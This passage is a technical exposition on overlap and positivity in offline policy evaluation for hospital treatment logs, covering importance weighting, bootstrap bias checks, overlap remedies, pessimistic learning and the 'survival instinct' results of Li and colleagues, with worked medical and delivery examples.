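The log alone cannot always show whether a dose is never given or only rarely given. If a dose never occurs among 300 similar patients, its propensity is probably below 1 percent, but it need not be zero. Guidelines and conversations with the staff are better evidence. A pessimistic method that counts records applies its largest penalty in both cases, because the count is zero. Someone deciding whether to wait for more data needs to know the difference, because more data can include the dose only if its propensity is above zero.

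### Twenty decisions in a row

In a sequence, positivity has to hold at each step given everything that came before. Let $h_t$ be a patient's recorded history up to decision $t$. The probability that the doctors' choices match a fixed plan $a_1,\dots,a_T$ all the way through is a product:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_b(a_t\mid h_t)$$

If the propensity is 0.9 at each decision, about 12 percent of trajectories still match the plan after 20 decisions. If it is 0.5, about one in a million does. In the intensive care unit, a week has 42 decisions, so with a propensity of 0.9, only 1.2 percent of patients follow the plan to the end.

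Even when every decision is randomized, the data can miss some sequences of decisions. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, considers a trial that randomizes a yes-or-no treatment at ten points in time. The trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to have less than a 1 percent chance of missing at least one of the 1,024 possible sequences. With three possible doses at each point, the same calculation gives about 920,000 patients.

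These figures apply to methods that match whole trajectories. A method that relies on the Markov assumption can join the first half of one patient's treatment to the second half of another's if both patients pass through the same state. Single-policy concentrability, for example, compares how often each state-action pair occurs under a policy and in the log, regardless of earlier history. The log can then cover a plan that no patient followed from start to finish. But the recorded state must contain everything relevant. If the drug's effect depends on the total dose a patient received over the past two days and the state omits this, the joined trajectories describe patients who could not exist.

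### Checking a log for overlap

According to Bonvini and colleagues, positivity is the only one of the usual causal assumptions that can be tested with data, even in principle. Yet *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 68 percent did not mention positivity and 25 percent reported checking for violations. Studies that used reinforcement learning tended to omit the causal assumptions more often than studies that used G methods, a family of statistical techniques for treatments that vary over time.

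The simplest check is to fit a model that predicts the doctors' choice from the recorded state and plot the resulting propensities separately for each dose. Values near zero are a warning sign, but the plot does not show how much they harm a particular estimate.

Importance weights bring the policy into the calculation. For a single decision, each patient's weight is the probability of the recorded dose under the new policy divided by its propensity:

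$$w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

For a sequence, the weight is the product of these ratios. A common summary is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals the number of patients when all weights are the same and falls toward 1 when one patient dominates.

Suppose the new policy gives a drug to everyone, and the log has 1,000 patients. Half of them had a propensity of 0.5 and half had a propensity of 0.02. On average, 250 patients in one half received the drug, each with a weight of 2, and 10 in the other half received it, each with a weight of 50. Everyone else has a weight of zero. The effective sample size is

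$$\frac{(250\cdot 2+10\cdot 50)^2}{250\cdot 2^2+10\cdot 50^2}=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{26{,}000}\approx 38$$

An estimate from these weights is about as noisy as a plain average over 38 patients, and ten people account for half of it.

If the doctors had never given the drug to anyone in the second half, the ten large weights would disappear and the effective sample size would rise to 250, even though the log would be less informative. Porter warns that as the number of treated patients in a group goes from a few to none, the variance of the estimate can fall while its bias grows rapidly. There are then no large weights to reveal the problem, but the weights average 0.5 over all patients when they should average about 1. Software that rescales the weights to sum to a fixed total removes this sign too. Adding an outcome model does not restore the missing evidence, because the estimate for the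 untreated group then depends entirely on the model.

#### Simulating logs with a known answer

Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, propose a test that looks for the bias directly, called the parametric bootstrap. Porter sets out the steps:

1. Fit one model of the propensities and one of the outcomes to the log. With the recorded patients, these models define an artificial hospital in which the true effect of treatment is known.
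2. Draw patients from the log, simulate a treatment and an outcome for each, and repeat this until there are, say, 1,000 artificial logs of the original size.
3. Apply the estimator to every artificial log and compare the average result with the known effect.

Porter suggests taking the bias seriously if it is as large as the estimate's standard error, or if correcting for it would change the conclusion.

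In one of Porter's simulations, the true effect was 1 and propensities ranged from 0.001 to almost 1. A weighting estimator overestimated the effect by 0.54 on average, and the bootstrap estimated this bias at 0.42. Analysts often limit extreme weights in such cases. Keeping the estimated propensities between 0.025 and 0.975 reduced the variance by 87 percent but doubled the bias, so an analyst who checked only the variance would have thought the estimate had improved. The bootstrap detected almost all of the larger bias. In another simulation, where one patient characteristic nearly determined the treatment, it detected only about 35 percent of the weighting estimator's bias. The bootstrap is optimistic by design because the fitted models are correct in the simulated hospital but may be wrong in the real one.

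Porter also applied the test to 401 changes of HIV treatment, to see whether certain viral mutations weaken the response to the drug lopinavir. One mutation was present in only 1 percent of cases. An estimator that combines models of outcomes and propensities gave a very large effect for it, 2.85 on a log scale of viral load, with a standard error of 0.14. The bootstrap estimated the bias at 0.37, more than twice the standard error. Resampling the real data instead gave a standard error of 2.77, so the data held almost no information about this mutation.

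#### Describing the patients with overlap

A hospital also needs to know which patients an evaluation covers. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, define the overlap set as the intersection of two regions:

$$\mathcal{O}^{\alpha,\epsilon}=\mathcal{S}^{\alpha}\cap\mathcal{B}^{\epsilon}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}^{\alpha}$ is the smallest region that contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the patients, and $\mathcal{B}^{\epsilon}$ contains the states in which every relevant dose has a propensity above $\epsilon$. In policy evaluation, the relevant doses are those the policy might give. The region $\mathcal{S}^{\alpha}$ is needed because a propensity model returns a number for any patient, even kinds of patients that are not in the log.

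The OverRule algorithm uses short logical rules to describe the region the data covers and the region within it where patients have overlap. It first learns rules that separate the real patients from artificial ones spread evenly over all possible measurements. Within the region these rules mark out, it fits a propensity model, labels each patient as having overlap or not, and learns a second set of rules that approximates the labels.

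Oberst and colleagues tried this on patients who received opioids after surgery, comparing high doses with lower ones. The rules, mostly about the type of surgery, placed 27 percent of patients in the overlap set and agreed with the underlying model at a balanced accuracy of 0.90 (the average of the accuracies inside and outside the set). Two surgeons and a medical student found the rules easy to interpret, but struggled with the double negatives in a version that described the excluded patients. When the method was applied to a treatment guideline for urinary tract infections, the overlap set consisted mainly of outpatients and uncomplicated inpatients, the patients to whom doctors apply the guideline in practice.

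Readable rules are somewhat less accurate than the model they are based on. In data from a job-training program where the true overlap set is nearly known, a propensity model identified the set with a balanced accuracy of 0.96, and the rules based on that model reached 0.88. That loss seems reasonable if the rules let a doctor see that an evaluation does not apply to their patient.

### Why recording more can make overlap worse

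Measuring more about each patient usually makes ignorability more plausible, because it records confounders that would otherwise be hidden. It also makes the doctors' choices easier to predict, which pushes the propensities toward zero or one. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how strong this second effect is.

The earlier example of the clammy patients shows both effects. While the record omits clamminess, the propensity to receive the drug is 0.5 for everyone. Once the staff record it, ignorability holds, but the propensities become 0.9 for clammy patients and 0.1 for the others.

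A pessimistic learner becomes more cautious as a result. With 1,000 patients and 95 percent confidence, its penalty for the drug was 0.07 when the record omitted clamminess. With the fuller record, the penalty is 0.23 for patients who are not clammy, because only about 50 of them received the drug. The learner then follows the doctors' usual choice in each group, which is better than withholding the drug from everyone, as it did before. The drug also helps patients who are not clammy, but the learner would need a log of roughly 9,000 patients to recommend it to them.

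D'Amour and colleagues derive limits that hold at any sample size. If every propensity lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, no method can predict the doctors' choice from the record with accuracy above $1-\eta$. So if $\eta=0.1$ and a model predicts treatment correctly 95 percent of the time, strict overlap fails.

Another limit concerns how different the treated and untreated patients can be. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the $p$ recorded variables are uncorrelated within each group, with a standard deviation of 1. Strict overlap then implies

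$$\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}\left|\mu_1^{(k)}-\mu_0^{(k)}\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4\right)}$$

where $\mu_1^{(k)}$ and $\mu_0^{(k)}$ are the averages of variable $k$ in the two groups. With $\eta=0.1$, the average difference can be at most 0.84 standard deviations for ten variables and 0.08 for a thousand. In the larger record, the groups must look almost as similar as in a randomized trial. Doctors who weigh many measurements when choosing a treatment are unlikely to produce such groups.

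This argument is weaker when the variables are highly correlated, for example because most of them reflect the same underlying severity of illness, or when only a few of them influence the choice. D'Amour and colleagues point out that such assumptions about the choice restrict what the confounders can be and may not be plausible.

An analyst could try to recover overlap without losing ignorability by leaving out variables that affect the doctors' choice but have no other connection with the outcome, such as the duty roster. Leaving out anything else risks bringing back the confounding. In the extreme case, doctors follow a strict rule and the record contains everything they look at, so ignorability holds but there is no overlap.

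The same reasoning makes good overlap in a hospital log slightly suspicious. If doctors treated patients with identical records differently, something caused the difference. It may have been the duty roster, which is harmless, or something the doctors saw but didn't record, such as the patient's appearance, and the propensities would look the same in both cases.

### Which question each remedy answers

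Petersen and colleagues observe that every remedy for poor overlap trades some closeness to the original question for a question the data can answer. We can compare these trade-offs using a hypothetical hospital that has equal numbers of mild, moderate and severe cases and a log large enough to make sampling error negligible.

| Condition | Propensity of drug | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
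|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Severe | 1.00 | 0.60 | No records |

The original question is how much higher average survival would be if every patient received the drug than if none did. The data can't determine a single answer, because every severe case was treated.

| Remedy | Question it answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | How much does the drug help patients with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9? | 10 points |
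| Overlap weights | How much does it help on average, if patients count for more when their treatment was less predictable? | 8 points |
| Incremental change | How much would survival rise if the odds of treatment were 1.5 times as high? | 0.3 points |
| Smoothness bounds | What range contains the original effect, if survival changes only gradually with severity? | −7 to 6 points |
| Pessimism | Which policy has the highest survival that the log can guarantee? | Treat moderate and severe cases |

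Trimming discards patients with extreme propensities, and 0.1 is a common threshold. In the example, only the moderate cases remain. With real data, the selection depends on estimated propensities, so it can be hard to tell which patients the result describes. Porter explains that trimming is riskier with a sequence of treatments, because earlier treatment may have affected the later measurements that determine who stays in the sample, and selecting on those measurements introduces new bias. Bonvini and colleagues describe a variant that leaves patients with extreme propensities on their usual treatment instead of discarding them. It compares two policies that the hospital could carry out for everyone. Only the moderate cases would be treated differently under the two policies, so average survival differs by 3.3 points.

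Overlap weights achieve something similar without a cutoff. Each treated patient gets the weight $1-e(s)$ and each untreated patient the weight $e(s)$, so patients in state $s$ count in proportion to $e(s)(1-e(s))$. This is 0.25 for moderate cases, 0.0475 for mild ones and zero for severe ones. No weight exceeds 1, but the result describes a weighted population that does not match any group of patients in the hospital.

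Kennedy's incremental interventions change the doctors' habits slightly instead of replacing them. They multiply the odds of treatment by a number $\delta$, so that the propensity $e$ becomes

$$q=\frac{\delta e}{\delta e+1-e}$$

With $\delta=1.5$, a propensity of 0.5 becomes 0.6 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.073. Propensities of zero and one don't change, so the method needs no positivity assumption. The method is especially useful for sequences of decisions. With a propensity of 0.5 at each of 20 decisions and $\delta=1.5$, the effective sample size is about 46 percent of the log, while only about one trajectory in a million would match a fixed plan.

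Sometimes only a small change in propensities is feasible. Bonvini and colleagues discuss therapy for people on probation. Nobody can realistically force them to attend, but free transport might make attendance more likely. Kennedy concedes that these effects are usually better for describing what a gradual change would do than for recommending the best treatment. The hospital learns that slightly more treatment would help slightly, but it would have to analyze the groups separately to learn that the benefit comes entirely from the moderate cases.

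#### Bounds on the missing part

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, keep the original question and accept a range as the answer. They split a policy's value into a part from states where the log contains the policy's action and a part from states where it does not. Importance weighting estimates the first part. For the other, they assume that the average outcome $\mu$ of an action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. In a state $s$ without records of the action, the outcome is then at least

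$$\max_{j}\big\{\hat\mu(s_j)-L\,d(s,s_j)\big\}$$

where $j$ runs over the patients in states where the action has a positive propensity, $\hat\mu(s_j)$ is the estimated outcome there and $d$ is the distance. The upper limit is the mirror image.

In the example, let the distance between neighboring levels of severity be 1 and let $L=0.2$. Untreated survival is 0.70 in moderate cases, so it must be between 0.50 and 0.90 in severe ones. The average effect of the drug is then between −7 and 6 points. Without the smoothness assumption, untreated survival in severe cases could be anything from 0 to 1, and the range would be −11 to 23. Khan and colleagues also consider the assumption that outcomes move in only one direction as a risk score rises. If sicker untreated patients never do better than less sick ones, untreated survival is at most 0.70 in severe cases, and the range shrinks to between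 −1 and 6.

The bounds depend on $L$. The log can show that a value of $L$ is too small, if outcomes among recorded patients differ by more than it allows, but not that the value holds for patients without records. Khan and colleagues tested the method on a yeast dataset, set up so that they knew the policy's true value. With 10,000 samples, $L=1$ was always incompatible with the fitted outcomes, while with $L=5$ the intervals contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 98 percent of trials. But $L=5$ is a weak assumption here, because it allows completely different outcomes for two cases that differ by 0.2 in one of the eight measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1. More data also helps slowly, since with eight measurements, halving the mean squared error of a bound can take about 32 times as many records.

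#### Where pessimism belongs

A pessimistic learner chooses the action with the highest lower bound on its outcome. In the severe cases, a penalty based on counts sets untreated survival to zero, the lowest possible value, so the learner chooses the drug. With the smoothness bound, the lower limit would be 0.50, and the learner would still choose the drug because survival with it is 0.60. The learner also treats the moderate cases and leaves the mild ones untreated. Average survival rises from 75.0 percent under the doctors to 76.7 percent, and this result does not rely on any guess about untreated severe cases.

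Pessimism therefore avoids policies whose value depends on actions the log does not cover, though it does not replace positivity. Avoiding them may be all the hospital needs to choose a treatment today. But the policy gives the same instruction for severe cases whether the drug saves or harms them. Under the smoothness assumption, survival without the drug could be as high as 0.90, which is 30 percentage points higher than with it. A careful trial might be worthwhile because of this upper limit, which a method that maximizes the lower limit discards.

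### What a perfect overlap plot cannot show

An overlap plot compares the recorded states of patients in the log with their recorded doses. It does not include outcomes, unrecorded information about those patients, or patients missing from the log.

Unrecorded variables can therefore make the plot look better than it should. The record that omitted clamminess had ideal propensities, even though it made a helpful drug look harmful. The parametric bootstrap would not detect the problem, because it simulates outcomes from models that omit the same variable.

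Missing cases can be just as hard to detect. Suppose 500 patients receive a high dose and 500 similar patients receive a low dose, and 70 percent of each group survives. If the record omits half the deaths in the high-dose group because those patients died after a transfer to another hospital, survival appears to be 82 percent with the high dose and 70 percent with the low dose. The propensity of the high dose, calculated from the remaining records, is 0.46, compared with 0.5 in the full record.

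The plot also doesn't show whether the common treatments were good ones. In the earlier example, where a unit's two treatments had survival rates of 10 and 12 percent, doctors who chose between them by tossing a coin would produce perfect overlap.

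## When staying within the data is safe

Jiang and Xie describe pessimism as staying within the current data distribution, the opposite of exploring. If everything in the log was safe, a policy that stays there ought to be safe too. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for this idea in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner rarely leaves the support of its data, and show that such learners can behave well even when the rewards in the log are replaced with zeros, random numbers or the opposite of the true rewards.

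### A key, some lava and the wrong rewards

Their smallest example is a grid of 25 squares, in which a program has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. At each step it moves forward, turns left or turns right. Reaching the key adds 1 point, touching lava subtracts 1 point, and any other step on the way subtracts 0.01. The log contains 100 identical runs that take the best route and 400 identical runs that hit the lava. A run ends as soon as the program touches lava, but a program that reaches the key stays there until the 20 steps are up.

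Li and colleagues trained pessimistic value iteration, the method of Jin, Yang and Wang, on four versions of this log. The rewards were the true ones in the first, zeros in the second, random numbers between 0 and 1 in the third, and the true ones with their signs reversed in the fourth, so that touching lava earned a point and reaching the key lost one. The learned policy reached the key every time and scored 0.92, the highest possible score. A program that copied the most frequent action in each state followed the 400 bad runs into the lava and scored −1.19.

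This happens because the recorded runs stop at the lava but continue to the end at the key. At each step, the algorithm gives the lowest possible value to any state without recorded actions, so the lava gets this value. With zero rewards and no penalty for small counts, the researchers' settings give the lava a value of −1 and the key a value of 0. With reversed rewards, the policy gets a point for touching the lava before the low value applies, so that value must be low enough to outweigh the point.

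### How penalties act as a constraint

Li and colleagues show that this behavior is general. Let $\tilde r$ be the rewards in the log, right or wrong, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of a state-action pair under the process that produced the data. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(\text{ever taking a pair with }\mu(s,a)=0\big)=0$$

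This constraint follows from a property called admissibility in the paper and is not written into the algorithm explicitly. An admissible algorithm performs nearly as well as any policy within the support, for every reward function that agrees with the log on recorded pairs and assigns at least some low value $-R$ to the others. Pessimistic methods have this property because all of these reward functions are consistent with the log, and the methods are designed for the worst of them.

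A short version of the argument shows how large $R$ has to be. Take a problem with $H$ decisions and logged rewards between −1 and 1. Let $E$ be the largest shortfall that the algorithm's guarantee allows, and let $k$ be the average number of decisions at which the learned policy takes a pair outside the support. Now pick the reward function that gives $-R$ for every such pair. The learned policy earns at most $H-Rk$ under it, while a policy that never leaves the support earns at least $-H$. The guarantee says that the difference is at most $E$, so

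$$-H-(H-Rk)\le E\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k\le\frac{2H+E}{R}$$

The probability of ever leaving the support is at most $k$. For a week of 42 decisions, with enough data that $E$ is negligible, keeping this probability below 1 percent requires an $R$ of 8,400. The algorithm must then assume that an unrecorded action could lose 8,400 points, while a recorded action gains or loses at most 1.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Li and colleagues prove admissibility for several algorithms, including the count-based method of Rashidinejad and colleagues, but not for conservative Q-learning. They call the resulting behavior a survival instinct, where "survival" means that the run stays within the data, not that a patient survives.

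#### Why copying single actions is not enough

In the grid, every action on the way to the lava has 400 records, so a rule that checks only whether the next action occurs in the log would allow all of them. The records run out one step later, when it is too late to turn back. Value iteration avoids this because it carries the low value at the lava back to earlier steps, where the program can still choose another route. If the program instead copied the log's actions in their original proportions, 80 percent of runs would still end in lava.

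Copying the logged actions can keep a policy within the data if the log consists of complete runs, with none cut short by an intervention or a time limit. Even then, the copy has to be very accurate. A copy with a 1 percent chance of leaving the data at each decision will leave it at some point in 34 percent of 42-decision runs. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) fits a neural network to the actions in a dataset without unsafe states, but warns that this does not strictly guarantee safety, because the fitted policy may still give some probability to states outside the dataset. The paper uses this policy only to constrain another learner.

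### When the data favor good behavior

A policy that stays within the data can still be useless. For it to be good, the log must have what Li and colleagues call a positive data bias. "Bias" here means a helpful tilt in the data and has nothing to do with an estimator's error. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\pi^*$ the best policy under it. The data have this bias, for a given set of possible wrong rewards, if every policy $\pi$ that comes within $\delta$ of solving the constrained problem for one of those rewards satisfies

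$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi)\le\epsilon+O(\delta)$$

for a small $\epsilon$. The smaller $\epsilon$ is, the less it matters which of the wrong rewards the learner used.

Data from a perfect expert have the strongest possible bias, because the only way to stay within the support is to do what the expert does. An expert who occasionally makes terrible choices can produce data without this bias, because those choices are also in the support. Imitation can still work well on these data, since it rarely copies rare choices. The grid is the reverse case, where 80 percent of the runs fail and imitation does badly, but every full-length run reaches the key.

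The grid has a length bias, meaning that longer runs are better. This bias typically arises when someone stops a run that is going badly. Li and colleagues prove a simple version for problems with a fixed number of steps. If every full-length run in the data scores within, say, 0.1 of the best policy's average, then any policy that always stays within the data also averages within 0.1 of the best.

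They describe pessimistic learning as doubly robust because it can succeed if either the rewards are right or the data have a positive bias. But they warn that the bias in real data may conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the right rewards would not produce the right behavior. For example, a learner that stays close to records of unfair decisions may reproduce the unfairness even if the rewards are relabeled.

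### Sixteen thousand agents

To see how often ordinary datasets have such a bias, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning are popular in practice. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts actions from a desired total reward and has no built-in pessimism. Each algorithm learned from the true rewards and from the three kinds of wrong reward, and each reported score is an average over ten training runs, with 50 test episodes per run.

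The main tests used 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of offline learning problems, with five datasets for each of three simulated robots. The hopper has one leg and the walker has two, and their episodes end when they fall. The half-cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps. Scores run from about 0 for random behavior to about 100 for an expert. These are some of the results for ATAC:

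| Dataset | Behavior policy | Copying | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

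The medium data come from a partly trained policy. On the hopper, those data have a strong length bias, since a run's score is almost proportional to how long the robot stays up. ATAC scored higher with any of the wrong rewards than with the true ones. With the wrong rewards, it kept the robot up for almost all of the 1,000 steps, compared with 808 with the true rewards and 457 for the behavior policy.

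The medium-replay data come from many different policies, so there are many ways to stay within them, and ATAC scores 24 to 53 points lower on the hopper with the wrong rewards than with the true ones. On the same data, PSPI with zero rewards never fell, but it scored only 32.4, against 101.4 with the true rewards, because staying up is not the same as doing the task. Varied data helps when the rewards are right but can hurt when they are wrong, which goes against the usual advice to make data as varied as possible.

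Half-cheetah runs are all the same length, so a run's length doesn't indicate its quality. On the medium data, training with the wrong rewards scored about the same as copying. The medium-expert data mix good and mediocre runs, and training on them with the wrong rewards produced a policy clearly worse than the one that gathered the data.

Conservative Q-learning was much less robust. On the walker's medium data it scored 81.4 with the true rewards, 2.0 with zero rewards and 1.2 with random ones. So a method can be conservative enough to learn well from correct rewards but still not reliably keep its policy within the data.

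#### Two ways in which the truth got in

The agents with wrong rewards saw no correct ones in training, but they had some indirect help from the true rewards when their settings were chosen. Li and colleagues tried up to four degrees of pessimism for each dataset and type of reward, ran the resulting policies in the simulator and kept the setting with the best true score. This selection was noisy. PSPI averaged 101.1 during tuning on one hopper dataset but only 58.8 in the final test with the same setting.

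They also deleted the final step of each fall from the hopper and walker logs before training with wrong rewards. On the hopper data from random behavior, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true rewards and the full logs, 18.8 with the true rewards after the deletion, and 22.6 with zero rewards after the deletion, so most of the improvement came from the deletion. On the hopper's medium data, ATAC scored 88.1 with the true rewards after the deletion, slightly less than with the wrong rewards.

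#### Robot arms

The experiments also included 15 tasks from Meta-World, which simulates jobs for a robot arm. Each dataset had 10 runs of a scripted controller and 100 runs of the same controller with random noise. When inserting a peg, copying succeeded 58 percent of the time on new goals, while ATAC succeeded 82 percent of the time with the true rewards and 92 percent with reversed rewards. When opening a drawer, copying succeeded 88 percent of the time, while ATAC succeeded 72 percent of the time with the true rewards and 35 percent with all rewards set to zero.

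The researchers introduced much of the bias in these datasets. In the original environment, every run lasts 500 steps whether or not it succeeds, so there is generally no positive bias. They changed it so that a run ends with a success marker when the arm reaches its goal, and the algorithms treat that marker as staying at the goal forever. This is a sensible way to record success, but it adds to the log information about the task that the rewards no longer supply.

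#### What later studies did with the finding

Li and colleagues recommend routinely checking benchmarks by training with wrong rewards, because a good score may come from the data instead of the algorithm's use of rewards. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use the score from zero rewards as a baseline for reward models learned from comparisons between runs. They observe that the reward has little effect on offline learning when all the data come from experts, but on most of their tasks the true rewards still scored higher than zeros. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, avoid D4RL because of the survival instinct. Their method also learns from comparisons, and a high score on D4RL might be weak evidence that it had learned from them.

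Both studies treat the effect as real and as a problem for measurement. Neither tests whether it makes behavior safe.

### Training only on harmless steps

Li and colleagues tested safety more directly with 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, in which a simulated point or car moves around hazards and incurs costs for unsafe behavior. They deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, without giving either algorithm any cost information. They compared both with the best specialized algorithm for each task, which used the full dataset and a cost limit.

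ATAC stayed within the benchmark's limit on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6, compared with 7 for the specialized algorithms, even with the best one chosen for each task. That is a good result for methods whose only information about danger was what was missing from the data. ATAC and PSPI did badly on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, where they reached between 2.4 and 6 times the limit, while the specialized algorithms ranged from 0.7 to 2.5 times. The researchers suspect that these datasets make a safe policy hard to learn.

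The limit is also more lenient than the theorem. It allows about 34 units of cost per episode, whereas a policy that never left the remaining data would incur none. In the best of the 32 results, ATAC incurred about 17 units, half the limit. The trained policies therefore left the harmless states regularly, even on the tasks where they met the benchmark's limit. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, and each comes from three training runs. Deleting the steps that incurred cost also changes the data to which the theorem applies, which creates other problems.

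### What the safety guarantee requires

A corollary of the theorem is that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy stays within the support, then a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, visit only safe states. This holds even if the rewards are wrong. The proof also relies on a complete description of the state, faithful records, strong pessimism and a lot of data.

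#### The data cover only safe states

This condition applies to the process that produced the data as well as to the log. Suppose a treatment causes a fatal reaction in one patient out of 1,000. A log with 1,000 records of this treatment has a 37 percent chance of containing no such reaction. The learner then gives the treatment only a small penalty, because it is common in the log and appears harmless, even though the reaction is in the support of the distribution that produced the data.

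How the data is recorded also matters. Li and colleagues explain that marking a fall as the end of an episode makes the algorithm treat the robot as staying in that final state forever. The fallen state then counts as part of the data, so a robot can stay within the data by falling. They deleted the falls for this reason. The corollary no longer guarantees safety once the data's support includes unsafe states.

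Someone also has to know which states are safe. The doctors who produced a log need not have acted safely throughout, since an analyst can delete the unsafe states, but only after identifying them. Much recent work asks for that knowledge openly:

- *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) describes an earlier method that treats states inside the data distribution as safe and those outside it as unsafe. The paper itself starts from data with safe and unsafe labels, and trains a filter to keep a controller away from both unsafe and unfamiliar states.
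- *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a list of unsafe states and a map of which transitions are possible. It then allows only actions from which the policy can still meet the safety requirement with a given probability.
- *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks each proposed action during use against an estimate of whether the system can remain safe afterward.

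These methods require more from the people who prepare the data, but unlike a penalty based on coverage, they can distinguish familiar dangers from harmless situations that are merely unfamiliar.

#### A safe policy exists within the support

Every state in the log can be safe even if no policy can guarantee staying in those states. Suppose every treatment in the log carries a 2 percent chance of a dangerous heart rhythm at each decision, and another team takes over when that happens, so the log contains no decisions about patients in that condition. Over 42 decisions, 57 percent of patients reach a state outside the log, whichever logged treatments they receive. A pessimistic learner still returns a policy here, but the corollary does not apply to it.

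The theorem assumes that some policy has exactly zero probability of leaving the data's support. Li and colleagues call this premise mild, which seems fair for a robot that can stop and stand still. It is demanding in medicine, where outcomes are partly random.

#### The state contains everything that safety depends on

Suppose a painkiller damages the liver at doses above 4 grams a day. In the log, each patient received one 3-gram dose, half of them in the morning and half in the evening. The recorded state contains only the time of day and the patient's pain level. Each dose appears in 1,000 records, so both have small penalties. If the reward is pain relief, the learner may well give both doses, a total of 6 grams a day.

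Each of these decisions is within the data, and every patient in the log was safe. The combination is dangerous, but the recorded state cannot represent it. If the state included the amount already given that day, a second dose of 3 grams would be a state-action pair with no records, so it would receive the largest penalty and the learner would avoid it.

A log can therefore be safe and still support a dangerous policy. Data from more patients would not help, because it would only shrink the penalties for the two separate doses. Someone has to know that the daily total matters and include it in the state.

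#### The records show what really happened

The theorem assumes that the next state in the log is the one the action produces. Suppose one high dose in 50 makes a patient's blood pressure collapse, and a nurse reverses this within minutes. The next scheduled reading is normal, and nobody logs the nurse's intervention. In the log, the dose always leads to a stable patient. If a hospital uses the learned policy where no nurse is watching, 18 percent of patients who receive ten such doses will have a collapse that nobody reverses.

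The penalty stays small, as it did for the clammy patients, because the misleading transition has plenty of records.

#### Pessimism is strong and data are plentiful

Stronger pessimism cannot make up for a small log. In the bound $(2H+E)/R$, a larger $R$ shrinks the $2H$ part, but the statistical error $E$ tends to grow with $R$. Li and colleagues show this for MOReL, which learns a model of the environment and assumes the worst wherever models that fit the data disagree. Their error bound is proportional to $R$ and to the inverse fourth root of the number of records. Dividing by $R$ leaves a term that only more data can reduce, and halving it takes 16 times as many records.

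These proofs apply to problems small enough to list in a table, and the researchers did not try to make the bounds tight. The proofs also do not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data when one exists. They do not cover the neural networks used in the experiments, so a user cannot use the theory to check whether a given setting is pessimistic enough.

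## When the logged behavior was unsafe

A delivery company wants software to choose how fast its vans drive on a certain road. Its log holds 10,000 trips. The drivers broke the speed limit on 9,500 of them and kept to it on 500. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts only travel time. With two options and 95 percent confidence, the usual penalty for a single decision gives these lower estimates:

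| Speed | Trips | Average reward | Penalty | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | 9,500 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Within the limit | 500 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The pessimistic learner chooses to speed. A greedy learner would too, but the penalty widens the gap between the options from 0.20 to 0.25. The penalty depends only on how often the drivers took each action, so it is the same whether they sped because it was safe or because they were in a hurry. With a log ten times as large, the penalized estimates would rise to about 0.90 for speeding and 0.68 for the other option, and the learner would still choose to speed.

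This log has no positive data bias to protect the learner, since a van can speed on every trip and still stay within the data. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* notes more generally that the constraints in ordinary offline methods do not imply safety, because those methods do not assume that the data exclude unsafe states.

### Three ways to record a crash

Suppose 19 of the speeding trips, or 0.2 percent, ended in a crash, and none of the slow ones did. How a learner can handle these crashes depends on where the company recorded them.

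If a log records drivers' choices and travel times but only the insurer has a record of crashes, no algorithm can learn from the log that speeding is dangerous. Another road, where speeding is harmless, could produce an identical log, and any algorithm that reads only the log would treat both roads alike.

If the log records crashes in a separate column, a method that only maximizes reward doesn't use that column. The company needs a method that also accepts a limit on crashes.

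If the company includes crashes in the reward, an ordinary pessimistic method takes them into account. For example, subtracting 150 for each crash lowers the average reward for speeding to 0.60, below the 0.70 for keeping to the limit.

### Whether a correct reward is enough

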